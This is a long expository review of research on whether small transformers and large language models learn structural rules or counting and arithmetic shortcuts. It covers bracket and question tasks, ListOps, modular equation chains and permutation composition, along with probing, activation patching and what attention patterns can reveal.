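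Copying a sentence gives no direct information about which verb to move in a question, but these models learn to predict every word, including those of the original sentence. To predict a verb after an embedded clause, a model has to connect it with a subject several words earlier, and the distance varies. Qin and colleagues argue that a tree tracks these connections more efficiently than a rule based on nearby words. Their data are therefore ambiguous about questions but not about sentence structure in general. In the bracket experiments, by contrast, both rules fit every training label.

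Results from a second task support the same conclusion. Changing "my zebra behind the peacocks smiled" to the present tense requires "smiles", to agree with "zebra", but a rule based on the nearest noun gives "smile". Here a short phrase separates the subject from its verb. When only 5 per cent of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models did worse than guessing on new sentences of this kind and about as well as guessing on centre-embedded ones. As the share of centre-embedded sentences rose towards half, most models learned to find the true subject in both kinds.

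When the question data mixed both kinds of copied sentence, many runs switched between the two rules throughout training, while their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. The runs that settled on one rule ended at either 0 or 100 per cent on the sentences where the rules give different answers. A single test at the end of training can therefore be misleading for an unstable run.

The variety of grammatical structures also mattered. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded sentences fixed but changed how many structures they had. With fewer than five, the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. With five to 20, training was often unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably applied the rule to new structures too.

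In 59 of 79 models trained on the question task, Li and colleagues also found an early attention head that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model produced the question. These models were more likely than the others to follow the hierarchical rule on new sentences. But flattening the heads' attention changed average accuracy by less than a point, so here the heads neither helped nor hindered the models in following the rule.

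Evidence from natural text supports the hierarchical rule less strongly. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on Wikipedia after removing sentences that could show that a verb agrees with its subject rather than the nearest noun. Models trained only on this ambiguous text scored 51 to 56 per cent on a test where guessing scores 50 per cent. Including such sentences in only the first of two training stages raised the score by 5.5 points when both stages were in English, but by at most 1.7 points when the first stage was in German, Russian or Japanese and the second was in English.

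Even the gain within English depended on shared vocabulary. When the researchers gave every English word piece a new identity for the second stage, the gain fell to 0.8 points. They had frozen the transformer's layers after the first stage, so the layers kept whatever they had learned about agreement, but the model could barely apply it to the new vocabulary.

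## Do similar shortcuts appear in arithmetic and in large language models?

Small transformers can learn to add up the numbers in an arithmetic problem while ignoring how its steps are connected. As with brackets and English questions, whether they do this depends heavily on the training examples. The evidence on large language models is more limited. Tests from 2026 show which tasks several of these models fail when they must answer immediately, but not which rules produce the wrong answers.

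### Chains of additions and subtractions

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early text generator, from scratch on problems like this one:

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?

The training problems had one to five steps, and all arithmetic was modulo 23, so every value was a whole number from 0 to 22. The model had to give the final answer without first writing the values of *a* and *b*. The researchers removed test problems whose earlier steps overlapped with those of training problems, so that the model couldn't recall an intermediate result.

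When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy on new problems of the trained lengths, 99 per cent with one step more than in training and nearly 90 per cent with two more. Activation patching, which swaps internal activations between inputs, indicated that the model worked through the steps one by one. Limiting how far back each token could attend gave further evidence of this. Each step takes up six tokens, and the model failed completely when each token could attend only to the last six. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached back to the previous step's result.

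With a fixed order, however, each equation uses the result of the one just before it. The model can therefore ignore the variable names and always take the latest value. Lin and colleagues removed this regularity by shuffling the equations in the training problems, and the new model did much worse:

| Steps | Tested in order (%) | Tested in reverse (%) | Tested in random order (%) | Problems with no subtracted variable (%) |
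|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 3 | 87 | 81 | 83 | 56 |
| 4 | 57 | 51 | 53 | 42 |
| 5 | 43 | 38 | 37 | 32 |
| 6 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 24 |

The last column follows from how the researchers generated the problems. Each step after the first has a one-quarter chance of subtracting a variable, so a problem with *s* steps has no such step with probability (3/4)^(*s* − 1). For longer problems, the model's accuracy is close to this probability.

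### Why subtracting a variable matters

In the example above, *a* is 8, *b* is 5 and *c* is 9. Adding up all the numbers with their signs, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, also gives 9. We can apply this rule without working out which equation feeds into which, and the result is the same however we shuffle the equations.

If the second equation is instead *b* = 3 − *a*, then *a* is 8, *b* is −5 and *c* is −1, which is 22 modulo 23. The same rule gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, which is wrong because subtracting *a* reverses the signs of the 6 and the 2 that were added to get it. To get the signs right, a model has to track which numbers went into each subtracted variable.

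Lin and colleagues sorted their test problems by the number of subtracted variables. These are the results for equations in random order, with 100 problems behind each accuracy:

| Variables subtracted | Share of five-step problems (%) | 3 steps (%) | 4 steps (%) | 5 steps (%) | 5 steps, larger model and more data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 1 | 42.2 | 73 | 23 | 9 | 100 |
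| 2 | 21.1 | 26 | 8 | 3 | 95 |
| 3 | 4.7 | – | 8 | 2 | 81 |
| 4 | 0.4 | – | – | 2 | 44 |

On five-step problems, one subtracted variable lowered the original model's accuracy from 90 to 9 per cent, when guessing would score about 4 per cent. Rarity can't explain the drop, because problems with one subtracted variable were the most common kind in training. The model trained on a fixed order did only slightly worse as the number of subtracted variables rose, even on seven-step problems.

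The shortcut describes only part of what the model learned. The model solved every two-step problem, including those that subtract a variable, and 73 per cent of three-step problems with one subtracted variable. It seems to have learned the correct method for short chains and to fall back on adding the numbers in longer ones. Examining the wrong answers would test for the shortcut more directly, since a model that follows it should answer 15 in the example above.

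Lin and colleagues also point out that the order of the equations at test time hardly affects accuracy, and take this as further evidence for the shortcut. This is weak evidence, because a perfect solver wouldn't be affected either. The variable names fix the calculation, so shuffling the equations never changes the correct answer, whereas shuffling the leaves of a majority tree often does.

The last column of the table shows results for a 24-layer model pretrained on ordinary text and then trained on 500,000 different five-step calculations, up from 25,000. It solved every problem with one subtracted variable and almost all of those with two. It failed mostly on problems with four, which make up only one in 256 of the five-step problems. Lin and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't fix the underlying flaw, but this model seems to handle the connections between equations well except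 in rare cases, rather than ignoring them.

### ListOps

Chains of equations have no branches. ListOps, a benchmark that Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, created to test whether networks can learn to parse, consists of nested lists of digits. Each list starts with an operation: maximum (MAX), minimum (MIN), median (MED) or sum modulo 10 (SM). For example,

[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0]

is 9, because the inner list gives 4 and the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0 is 9. If we move the 9 into the inner list, we get [MAX 2 [MIN 9 4 7] 0], which is only 4. The two expressions contain the same symbols, so a rule that ignores the brackets has to get one of them wrong.

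All four operations ignore the order of their arguments, so only the grouping matters, as in a majority tree. Here, though, the brackets show the grouping.

Nangia and Bowman trained networks on 90,000 expressions. An LSTM reached 74.4 per cent accuracy. A network given the correct tree for each expression reached 98.7 per cent with one eighth of the LSTM's width. Two networks designed to find the tree themselves did worse than the LSTM, at 64.8 and 61.0 per cent.

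### How far do simple rules get on ListOps?

A score of 74 per cent looks high for a network that hasn't learned to parse, so we compare it with what cruder rules would score. We assume that every list has three arguments and that all digits and all operations are equally likely. Choosing at random among maximum, median and minimum is then the same as choosing one of the three arguments at random, so every digit is equally likely. A sum modulo 10 is also equally likely to be any digit. The same holds at every level of nesting, so guessing scores 10 per cent.

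A model that looks only at the first operation can average about 20 per cent accuracy, however deep the expression is. If the operation is MAX, the best guess is 9, which is right with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent. For MIN, a guess of 0 is equally accurate. For a median, the best guess is 4 or 5, which is right 14.8 per cent of the time, and for a sum no guess is right more than 10 per cent of the time. The rule is more accurate on longer lists, because the maximum is more often 9 and the minimum more often 0. On a single list of random digits, it scores 28 per cent with five digits and 39 per cent with nine.

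A model could also use the bag of digits, meaning which digits occur and how often, without the brackets. If an outer MAX list contains three inner lists of three digits each, answering with the largest of the nine digits is right about 39 per cent of the time. The smallest digit does equally well for MIN. Using these two rules, along with the best fixed guesses for medians and sums, scores about 26 per cent overall. The bag becomes less useful in longer expressions, where almost every digit occurs somewhere. For example, 27 random digits include at least one 9 in 94 per cent of cases.

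These rules fall far short of 74 per cent, so the LSTM must have used some of the structure. But it may not have evaluated whole trees. In [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0], the 9 in the outer list determines the answer, so a model can skip the inner list. A network that recognises the outer list and ignores most of the nested content could score well above these rules.

The operations also cause errors unrelated to parsing. In *Opening the Black Box* (2023), Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on expressions of 200 to 400 symbols, based on the longer version of ListOps in *Long Range Arena* (2020), and it scored 61.6 per cent. When they replaced the sum and the median with operations that pick the first or last item of a list, the score rose to 95.1 per cent, although the expressions were still nested. A low score on ListOps may therefore reflect trouble with modular addition as much as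 a failure to follow the tree.

### Transformers with and without tree-like designs

Ordinary transformers can do well on ListOps when the test resembles the training data. *The Neural Data Router* (2021) reports that they are near-perfect at the depths seen in training but do poorly on deeper expressions. The newer experiments therefore focus on longer and deeper inputs.

Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, trained several networks on a million expressions of 5 to 40 symbols, with at most three levels of nesting and nine arguments per list. They then tested longer expressions, some of them with up to five levels and 14 arguments:

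| Network | Up to 3 levels, average over lengths (%) | Up to 3 levels, longest inputs (%) | Up to 5 levels and 14 arguments, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level recursive tree | 89.9 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Balanced binary tree | 84.1 | 72.5 | 53.1 |
| Transformer favouring nearby symbols | 68.2 | 55.1 | 41.7 |
| LSTM | 65.9 | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| Transformer without position codes | 37.3 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
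| Transformer with sine and cosine codes | 35.9 | 9.8 | 22.9 |

The tree-like networks did best. The balanced one combines neighbouring symbols in pairs, then neighbouring pairs, and so on, regardless of the brackets, so its advantage doesn't come from following the expression's own tree. Repeatedly combining neighbours may suit nested lists better than a fixed stack of layers. The transformer without position codes scored in the range that guessing from the first operation can reach on long lists, so its results are weak evidence of parsing. The transformer with sine and cosine codes did no better than guessing on the longest inputs in the middle column.

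The best recent result comes from a network built to follow the expression's tree. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* describes this model for ListOps, which has only 4,416 parameters. In each pass, the model counts brackets to find the most deeply nested lists, adds up the symbols within each of those lists, and looks up the result for that combination. The next pass does the same one level higher. The model ignores order within a list, which doesn't affect the answer because the operations don't depend on order.

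Nine of ten training runs on expressions with one or two levels found an exact solution. The resulting models scored 100 per cent at every depth from 3 to 30, on inputs of up to 41,389 symbols. Transformers that also reuse one layer but have ordinary attention scored 37 to 43 per cent at depth 3 and 7 to 12 per cent at depth 10. These lists had at most three arguments, so predicting from the first operation alone would have scored roughly 17 to 20 per cent, which is more than the transformers with ordinary attention scored at depth 10.

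The perfect score therefore depends on a design that already contains most of the method, including bracket counting and separate processing of each list. Training has to find the right settings for these built-in parts. Even writing out every intermediate value doesn't guarantee success on deeper inputs. In *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a transformer that wrote out these values got 99.6 per cent of expressions entirely right at the greatest depth it was trained on, but only 33.0 per cent one level deeper.

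### Large language models that answer at once

Lin and colleagues gave their arithmetic problems to four large language models from 2024 and had them answer without writing out the steps. The problems had three steps, and all values stayed between 0 and 22 so that the models didn't need modular arithmetic. In one version, sentences about numbers of apples replaced the equations. With the sentences in order, GPT-4o solved 94 per cent of problems with no subtracted variable, 47 per cent with one and 28 per cent with two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 98, 79 and 35 per cent.

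The number of steps can't explain the drop, since GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. The small model trained on shuffled equations showed a similar pattern, but this doesn't prove that the large models used the same rule, because subtracting a variable may also be harder for a model that follows the steps. The large models are now two years old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

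Altabaa and colleagues published a broader test in October 2026. They gave five large language models a description of each task, three solved examples and a new input. The newest model, GPT-5.4 mini, is from March 2026, so the results may understate what the strongest models can now do. In the main test, the models had to answer directly. The researchers also ran GPT-5, from August 2025, and had it write out its reasoning before answering.

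The tasks cover counting, nesting and composition. For counting, a model decides whether at least half the bits in a string are 1. For nesting, it reads a string of brackets and lists which symbols could legally follow at each point. For composition, it starts at the last letter of a string and follows links, each leading from a letter to the one just after that letter's most recent earlier copy. In "c d a c b a", the first link leads from the final *a* to the second *c*, and the next leads to *d*.

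A task counts as solved if at least one model passes the 90 per cent mark at the largest size. That size was 256 for small transformers trained on the task and 128 for the language models.

| Task | Small trained transformers | Language models, direct answer | GPT-5, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of a string of bits | solved | not solved | solved |
| Brackets nested at most four deep | solved | not solved | not solved |
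| Following one link | solved | not solved | solved |
| Following two or three links | not solved | not solved | solved |
| Finding a given edge in a list | not solved | solved | solved |

When they answered directly, the language models reliably solved only tasks that amount to spotting a single item, such as a 0 in a string of ones or a particular edge in a list. They could sometimes find the majority of a short string, but not of 128 bits. The encoders' shortcut for majority trees was also a count, so a language model that can't directly find the majority of 128 bits couldn't reliably apply that shortcut to a large tree, let alone evaluate the tree.

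Written reasoning changed most of these results. GPT-5 solved most tasks at all tested sizes, including chains of two and three links. The exceptions were the bracket tasks, binary addition, and one task that requires looking up three bits and checking whether all are 1.

The answer format probably causes the bracket failures, as Altabaa and colleagues suggest. For 128 pairs of brackets, the model has to produce 257 lists of legal next symbols, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If it got each list right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would give a perfect answer only 77 per cent of the time. GPT-5 may therefore be able to tell whether brackets nest despite these failures.

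These tests measure whether a model succeeds but don't show what it does when it fails. Testing a language model on pairs like the two ListOps expressions above would show more directly whether it ignores structure.

### Is composition a problem of architecture or of data?

The small transformers in the same study could follow one link in strings of any tested length, but they learned to follow two links only in strings of eight letters and never learned to follow three. They also failed to learn whether a given edge was in a list when trained with labels for only the final answer. They mostly succeeded when the researchers labelled every edge as a match or not and put the question before the list. As with the subtree labels on majority trees, more informative training helped the network learn a solution it could already represent.

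Venuto and Venuto (2026) found in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* that changing the data can be enough, even without labels for the intermediate steps. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about 200 entities. One fact might be that Ada's teacher is Ben, and another that Ben's home town is Leeds. The model had to name the home town of Ada's teacher without first naming Ben.

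Training included every fact on its own, but only 95 per cent of the facts also appeared in two-step questions. With ordinary training data, the model learned to answer new two-step questions built from those facts. It scored near zero on questions built from the remaining 5 per cent.

In a two-step question, the second relation ("home town") comes one position later than it does in a single fact. Venuto and Venuto therefore repeated all the facts with a placeholder token that moved the relation to the later position. They added no new two-step questions and didn't change the network. After long training, the model also answered the two-step questions about the held-out facts.

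The extra copies worked only if both groups of facts were repeated in the new position and training included two-step questions. When the researchers repeated just the held-out facts, the model still failed on them, and when they removed all two-step questions, it failed on both groups. The model evidently needed examples of how to combine facts, and it needed to see the held-out facts in a form that let it use the same method. The researchers tested only two-step questions about artificial facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same remedy would work for longer chains or for models trained on ordinary text.

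## What can a model's internals show?

Shuffling and similar tests compare a model's answers. Researchers can also study the model's activations, the vectors it computes on the way to an answer. A probe tests whether the activations contain a piece of information, and activation patching tests whether the model uses it.

### Probes and patching

To build a probe, we run a trained model on many inputs and save one vector from each run, such as the vector of a particular leaf after the first layer. We then train a small classifier, usually linear, to predict some quantity from the saved vectors, without changing the model. We measure the classifier's accuracy on new inputs.

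On a majority tree, we could probe a leaf's vector for the majority of its group of three. If the encoder evaluates the lowest level of the tree in its first layer, the probe should reach 100 per cent. If the encoder only counts, the vector need contain only the leaf's own value, its position and the sum of all 27 leaves. A leaf matches its group's majority 75 per cent of the time, so a probe can score 75 per cent from the leaf's value alone, and the sum barely improves this score. A score of 75 per cent would therefore be no evidence that the encoder computes the group's value.

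The probe should also read only one position at a time. The majority of three bits is a threshold on their sum, so a linear probe that reads all three siblings can compute it from the raw input, even if the network has computed nothing.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. An encoder could hold the leaf sum in some vector and still evaluate the tree exactly. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket models, for example, removing the nesting depth from the activations hardly affected accuracy.

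Activation patching tests use directly. We choose a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one that differs slightly and has a different answer. We run the model on the clean input and save its activations, then run it on the corrupted input and overwrite some activations with the saved ones. If the output moves towards the clean answer, the model uses something in the activations we replaced. A common measure of this movement is

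(*D*_patched − *D*_corrupted) / (*D*_clean − *D*_corrupted),

where *D* is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. It is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer.

On a majority tree, we could patch the vectors of one group after the first layer and compare two changes to that group, from 110 to 100 and from 111 to 110. Each removes a single 1, so in a counting encoder both should move the score for the root by about the same amount. In an encoder that evaluates the tree, the first change should flip the root whenever the group's vote is decisive, and the second should have no effect. (The second pair has the same root, so there we would measure the raw change in the score.)

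### Two ways to compose permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) applied both methods to models that track a series of rearrangements. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives BAC and then BCA. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB, so the result depends on the order of the swaps.

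Every rearrangement, or permutation, takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, which is called its parity. The answer's parity depends only on how many permutations in the sequence are odd, so shuffling the sequence can't change it.

The models read sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects and had to give the arrangement after every step. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Li, Guo and Andreas considered four methods that a transformer might use, and worked out what probes and patching should find for each:

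| Method | Arrangements a probe can read | Parities a probe can read | Shortest clean prefix that restores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per layer | One more per layer | One more per layer, or none | Grows by one position per layer |
| All steps at once | All, after a few layers | All, after a few layers | Whole sequence, after a few layers |
| Neighbours in pairs | Doubles with each layer | Doubles with each layer, or none | Doubles with each layer |
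| Parity first, then the rest in pairs | Doubles with each layer | All, after a few layers | Doubles if parities match, otherwise soon the whole sequence |

In the pairwise method, the first layer combines each position's permutation with its neighbour's. The second layer combines these products into products of four, the third into products of eight, and so on, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. This works because the steps can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. In a majority tree, regrouping the inputs can change the result, but reordering them within a group doesn't.

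The last column of the table describes a version of patching in which the clean and corrupted sequences differ only in their first permutation. The researchers restored the clean activations at one layer, from the start of the sequence up to some position. In a pairwise computation on eight permutations, the first permutation's effect on the final answer is carried by position 2 after the first layer, position 4 after the second and position 8 after the third. Restoring a prefix that ends before the relevant position should therefore have no effect.

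If a model computes parity first, a patch after the early layers can restore everything except the parity. The prediction should then move only partway towards the clean answer when the two sequences have different parities.

The trained models fell into two clusters, which matched the last two methods in the table. Whenever patching suggested one of these methods, probing suggested the same one. In parity-first models with three objects, a probe after about two layers gave the correct arrangement a probability of one third, as expected from parity alone, since three of the six arrangements have each parity.

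These models also had early attention heads that attended mostly to odd permutations. In one three-object model, the strongest of these heads did so at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3 per cent for the highest-scoring head in a pairwise model.

Li, Guo and Andreas caution that these signatures are necessary but not sufficient. A model that uses the pairwise method should show the pairwise pattern, but a more complicated method might show it too. The signatures are therefore more useful for ruling methods out than for confirming them. They found no sign of the step-by-step method or of the method that handles all steps at once, although that second method is possible with three objects.

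A parity-first model uses a feature that ignores order as part of a solution that depends on order. Someone who found only the attention heads that track odd permutations might conclude that the model was just counting, even though it gives the correct arrangement, which depends on order. For the same reason, finding the leaf sum inside a majority-tree encoder would not prove that the encoder only counts. The evidence that it only counts is mainly its accuracy and its response to shuffling.

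Failed probes can mislead too. In some pairwise models, a linear probe could not read the parity from any layer, although the last layer contained the full arrangement, which determines the parity. The timing of a probe can also matter. In *PermuFormer*, Kvinge (2026) trained a transformer on 306 tasks about permutations and found that a linear probe could read some answers as soon as the model had processed the question, but others only after the model had generated several tokens.

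### Long inputs, chance and earlier training

Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and then accuracy dropped sharply. The pairwise models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-first models did. The parity-first models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the arrangement wrong, while the pairwise models lost accuracy on both at the same lengths.

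The same difference appeared during training. Parity-first models learned the parity over all 100 steps before they learned the arrangements, while pairwise models learned both together, a little further along the sequence at a time.

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests that transformers composing permutations of five objects learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. This is hard to reconcile with a single pairwise method that works for every length, though the difference may come from how the two studies trained their models.

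Which method a model learned depended partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training data could switch it. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, whether or not they had been pretrained on ordinary text. Pythia models tended to learn the pairwise method if they had been pretrained and the parity-first method if they had not. Model size made little difference.

A preliminary task could determine which method a model learned. When Li, Guo and Andreas first trained models to predict only the parity, the models then learned the parity-first method, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have tended to learn the pairwise one.

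To encourage the pairwise method, the researchers first trained new models to predict the next symbol in artificial documents. Each document mixed a few "topics", and each topic favoured certain permutations. Models trained on these documents always learned the pairwise method later, while training on documents of random symbols had no effect. It isn't obvious why the topics helped, since the order of the symbols in such a document carries no information. Starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them made no clear difference.

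### Labels after every step

These models received much more supervision than an encoder trained only on root labels. Their training loss covered the arrangement after each of the 100 steps, so they could learn short sequences first and build on them.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) show how much such labels can matter. They trained small transformers to compose permutations of five objects and answer without writing out any steps. With labels after every step, 21 of 27 models learned the parity of sequences of 16 to 128 permutations. With a label only for the final answer, models trained to predict just the parity stayed at 48 to 50 per cent accuracy on sequences of 16 to 64. Models trained to predict the full arrangement did no better after 120,000 training steps than after the usual 6,000 to 10,000, and a probe could not find the parity inside them.

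Models trained on final answers also failed at addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter, even with only eight numbers.

Training with labels after every step doesn't always produce an exact solution. In another task, the order-free part of the answer narrows 60 possibilities down to four. With sequences of 64 and 128 steps, the models of He, Fan and colleagues almost always found the right set of four but did no better than chance within it, getting 25 per cent of answers right. An exact method with a fixed number of layers exists for this task, but the models didn't learn it. This is closer to the result on majority trees, because the models learned only the part of the answer that counting can provide.

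Liu, Ash and colleagues varied the number of labels more gradually by hiding each intermediate state with some probability. On permutations of five objects, transformers could fail to find a good solution as labels became rarer, while LSTMs still did well.

### Exact answers by unexpected steps

A model can be exact without computing the intermediate values we expect. For example, a robot moves left or right along a row of cells and stays put when it runs into a wall. The obvious way to find its final position is to update its position after every move, but we can also find the last time it was at a wall and add up the left and right moves since then. Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do this for a row of any fixed length, and they find attention heads in trained models that pick out the most recent visit to each wall.

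Such a model gets every answer right, but a probe of its early layers might not find the robot's position after each move. Similarly, on a majority tree, failing to find the group majorities after the first layer would not prove that an encoder counts.

The robot is an automaton, a machine that updates a state after each input symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that a transformer can exactly reproduce any automaton with a fixed number of states, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Each symbol acts as a function from old states to new ones. The network combines neighbouring functions in pairs, as in the pairwise method for permutations, so it doesn't have to calculate the states one by one.

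A transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate many automata on inputs of any length. A theorem from the 1960s shows that these automata can be built from simple memory cells and counters that wrap around like a clock, both of which transformers can reproduce easily. This class includes the automaton that tracks permutations of three objects but not the one that tracks permutations of five, which a fixed number of layers could simulate at every length only if the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 were equal.

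Training can find exact or nearly exact solutions of this kind. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained models on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols with labels for every state. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs with a suitable number of layers exceeded 99 per cent accuracy. Individual runs were unstable, and some lost accuracy as training continued.

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) show how depth helps networks combine a sequence of elements under a reversible rule, such as addition modulo 10 or the composition of permutations. A network with one hidden layer has to combine the whole sequence at once. For addition modulo 10, their construction uses 5,760 hidden units for eight numbers and about 2.8 million for 16, and they prove that growth of this kind is unavoidable in general. A deeper network can combine neighbours in pairs, so its width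 per pair doesn't have to grow with the length of the sequence.

These deep solutions are constructions, and Marchetti and colleagues don't prove that training finds them. They also leave open when training leads transformers to the fixed-depth solutions instead of the pairwise one.

### What attention patterns leave open

Attention patterns are easy to display, but they may not reveal a model's method. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that very different patterns can implement the same bracket rule. The models predict the next bracket in strings with several types of bracket, which depends on the last unmatched opening bracket. The expected pattern is for each position to attend to that bracket.

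A pair of brackets that has already closed should not affect the prediction. In the two-layer transformers that Wen and colleagues analyse, the contributions of the two brackets must therefore cancel. This condition is necessary for correct predictions at every length, and it is sufficient given a suitable first layer and feed-forward network. Many attention patterns satisfy it, including equal attention to all earlier positions, which does not reflect the nesting.

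The attention patterns of trained models also varied widely. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points on two types of bracket nested at most four deep. All were at least 97 per cent accurate on strings like those in training. On one test string, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The degree to which matched brackets cancelled was a better guide to behaviour than the attention patterns were. Models with fuller cancellation tended to do better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and training that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy at those lengths.

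Inspecting a single weight matrix is no more reliable. Wen and colleagues prove that deleting weights from a large random network can produce close copies of two quite different transformers, with the two copies sharing any chosen weight matrix.

These results concern methods that examine one part of a network in isolation. They fit the evidence from the bracket classifiers, where some attention heads that helped predict which rule a model followed made the model follow that rule less closely. Patching avoids part of the problem because it measures the effect on the final output.

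But patching mixes activations from two inputs, which can put a network in a state that no real input would produce. He, Fan and colleagues show a similar problem in written reasoning. They built two models that write identical reasoning and always answer correctly. When they shuffled the tokens of the reasoning, one model still always answered correctly and the other did about as well as guessing, although the answer could still be recovered from the shuffled tokens. A drop in accuracy after an intervention may therefore mean only that the model handles unusual input badly.

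### Predicting a model's errors

We can also test an account of a model's method by using it to predict where the model will fail. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) did this in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* with small transformers that add one to a binary number. For example, adding one to 1011 turns the ones at the end into zeros and the zero before them into a one, giving 1100.

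The researchers changed tokens and swapped positional encodings while a model wrote its answer, and worked out that the model first finds where the final run of ones begins. It then copies the digits up to the zero before that run, writes a 1 in place of the zero, and fills the remaining places with zeros. When they gave the digit before the run the positional encoding of another place, the model began writing the 1 and the zeros at the next step. Corrupting the digits it had already written had much less effect.

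This method should fail on numbers made only of ones. The correct answer to 111 is 1000, but there is no earlier zero to change, and the answer needs an extra digit. The model failed on every such number. In 91 per cent of all its errors, the answer had one zero too few, which the reconstructed method explains. The 91 per cent figure comes from one task, with digits in their usual order and one learning-rate setting. With the digits reversed, the models used a different method.

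Numbers made only of ones are also rare. The largest training set, which ran from 1 to 131,072, had just 17. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2024), a longer account of this work, attributes such failures to shortcuts that miss cases with few training examples.

The 2023 experiments also included a task in which the model had to list the values of a tree written with brackets. When each parent had to come before its children, the values were already in the right order in the input, so a model could solve the task without using the tree, by copying the values and skipping the brackets. Models learned this version and could apply it to trees with new shapes. When each parent had to come between its left and right subtrees, copying no longer worked, and the models failed completely.

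Patching shows that certain activations affect the output on the inputs we tried, but it may leave the rest of the computation unexplained. Predicting a model's errors tests the whole account of the computation on new inputs and doesn't require access to the model's internals. However, it can't distinguish two methods that make the same errors. The pairwise and parity-first models were both almost perfect up to their training length, so their answers there gave little sign of the difference that probes and patching revealed.

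On majority trees, an encoder that counts leaves as well as possible should be wrong on exactly those inputs where the majority value of the leaves differs from the value of the root. Checking this prediction input by input would be a stricter test than comparing two accuracies. If the encoder made other errors, patching could help find their cause.
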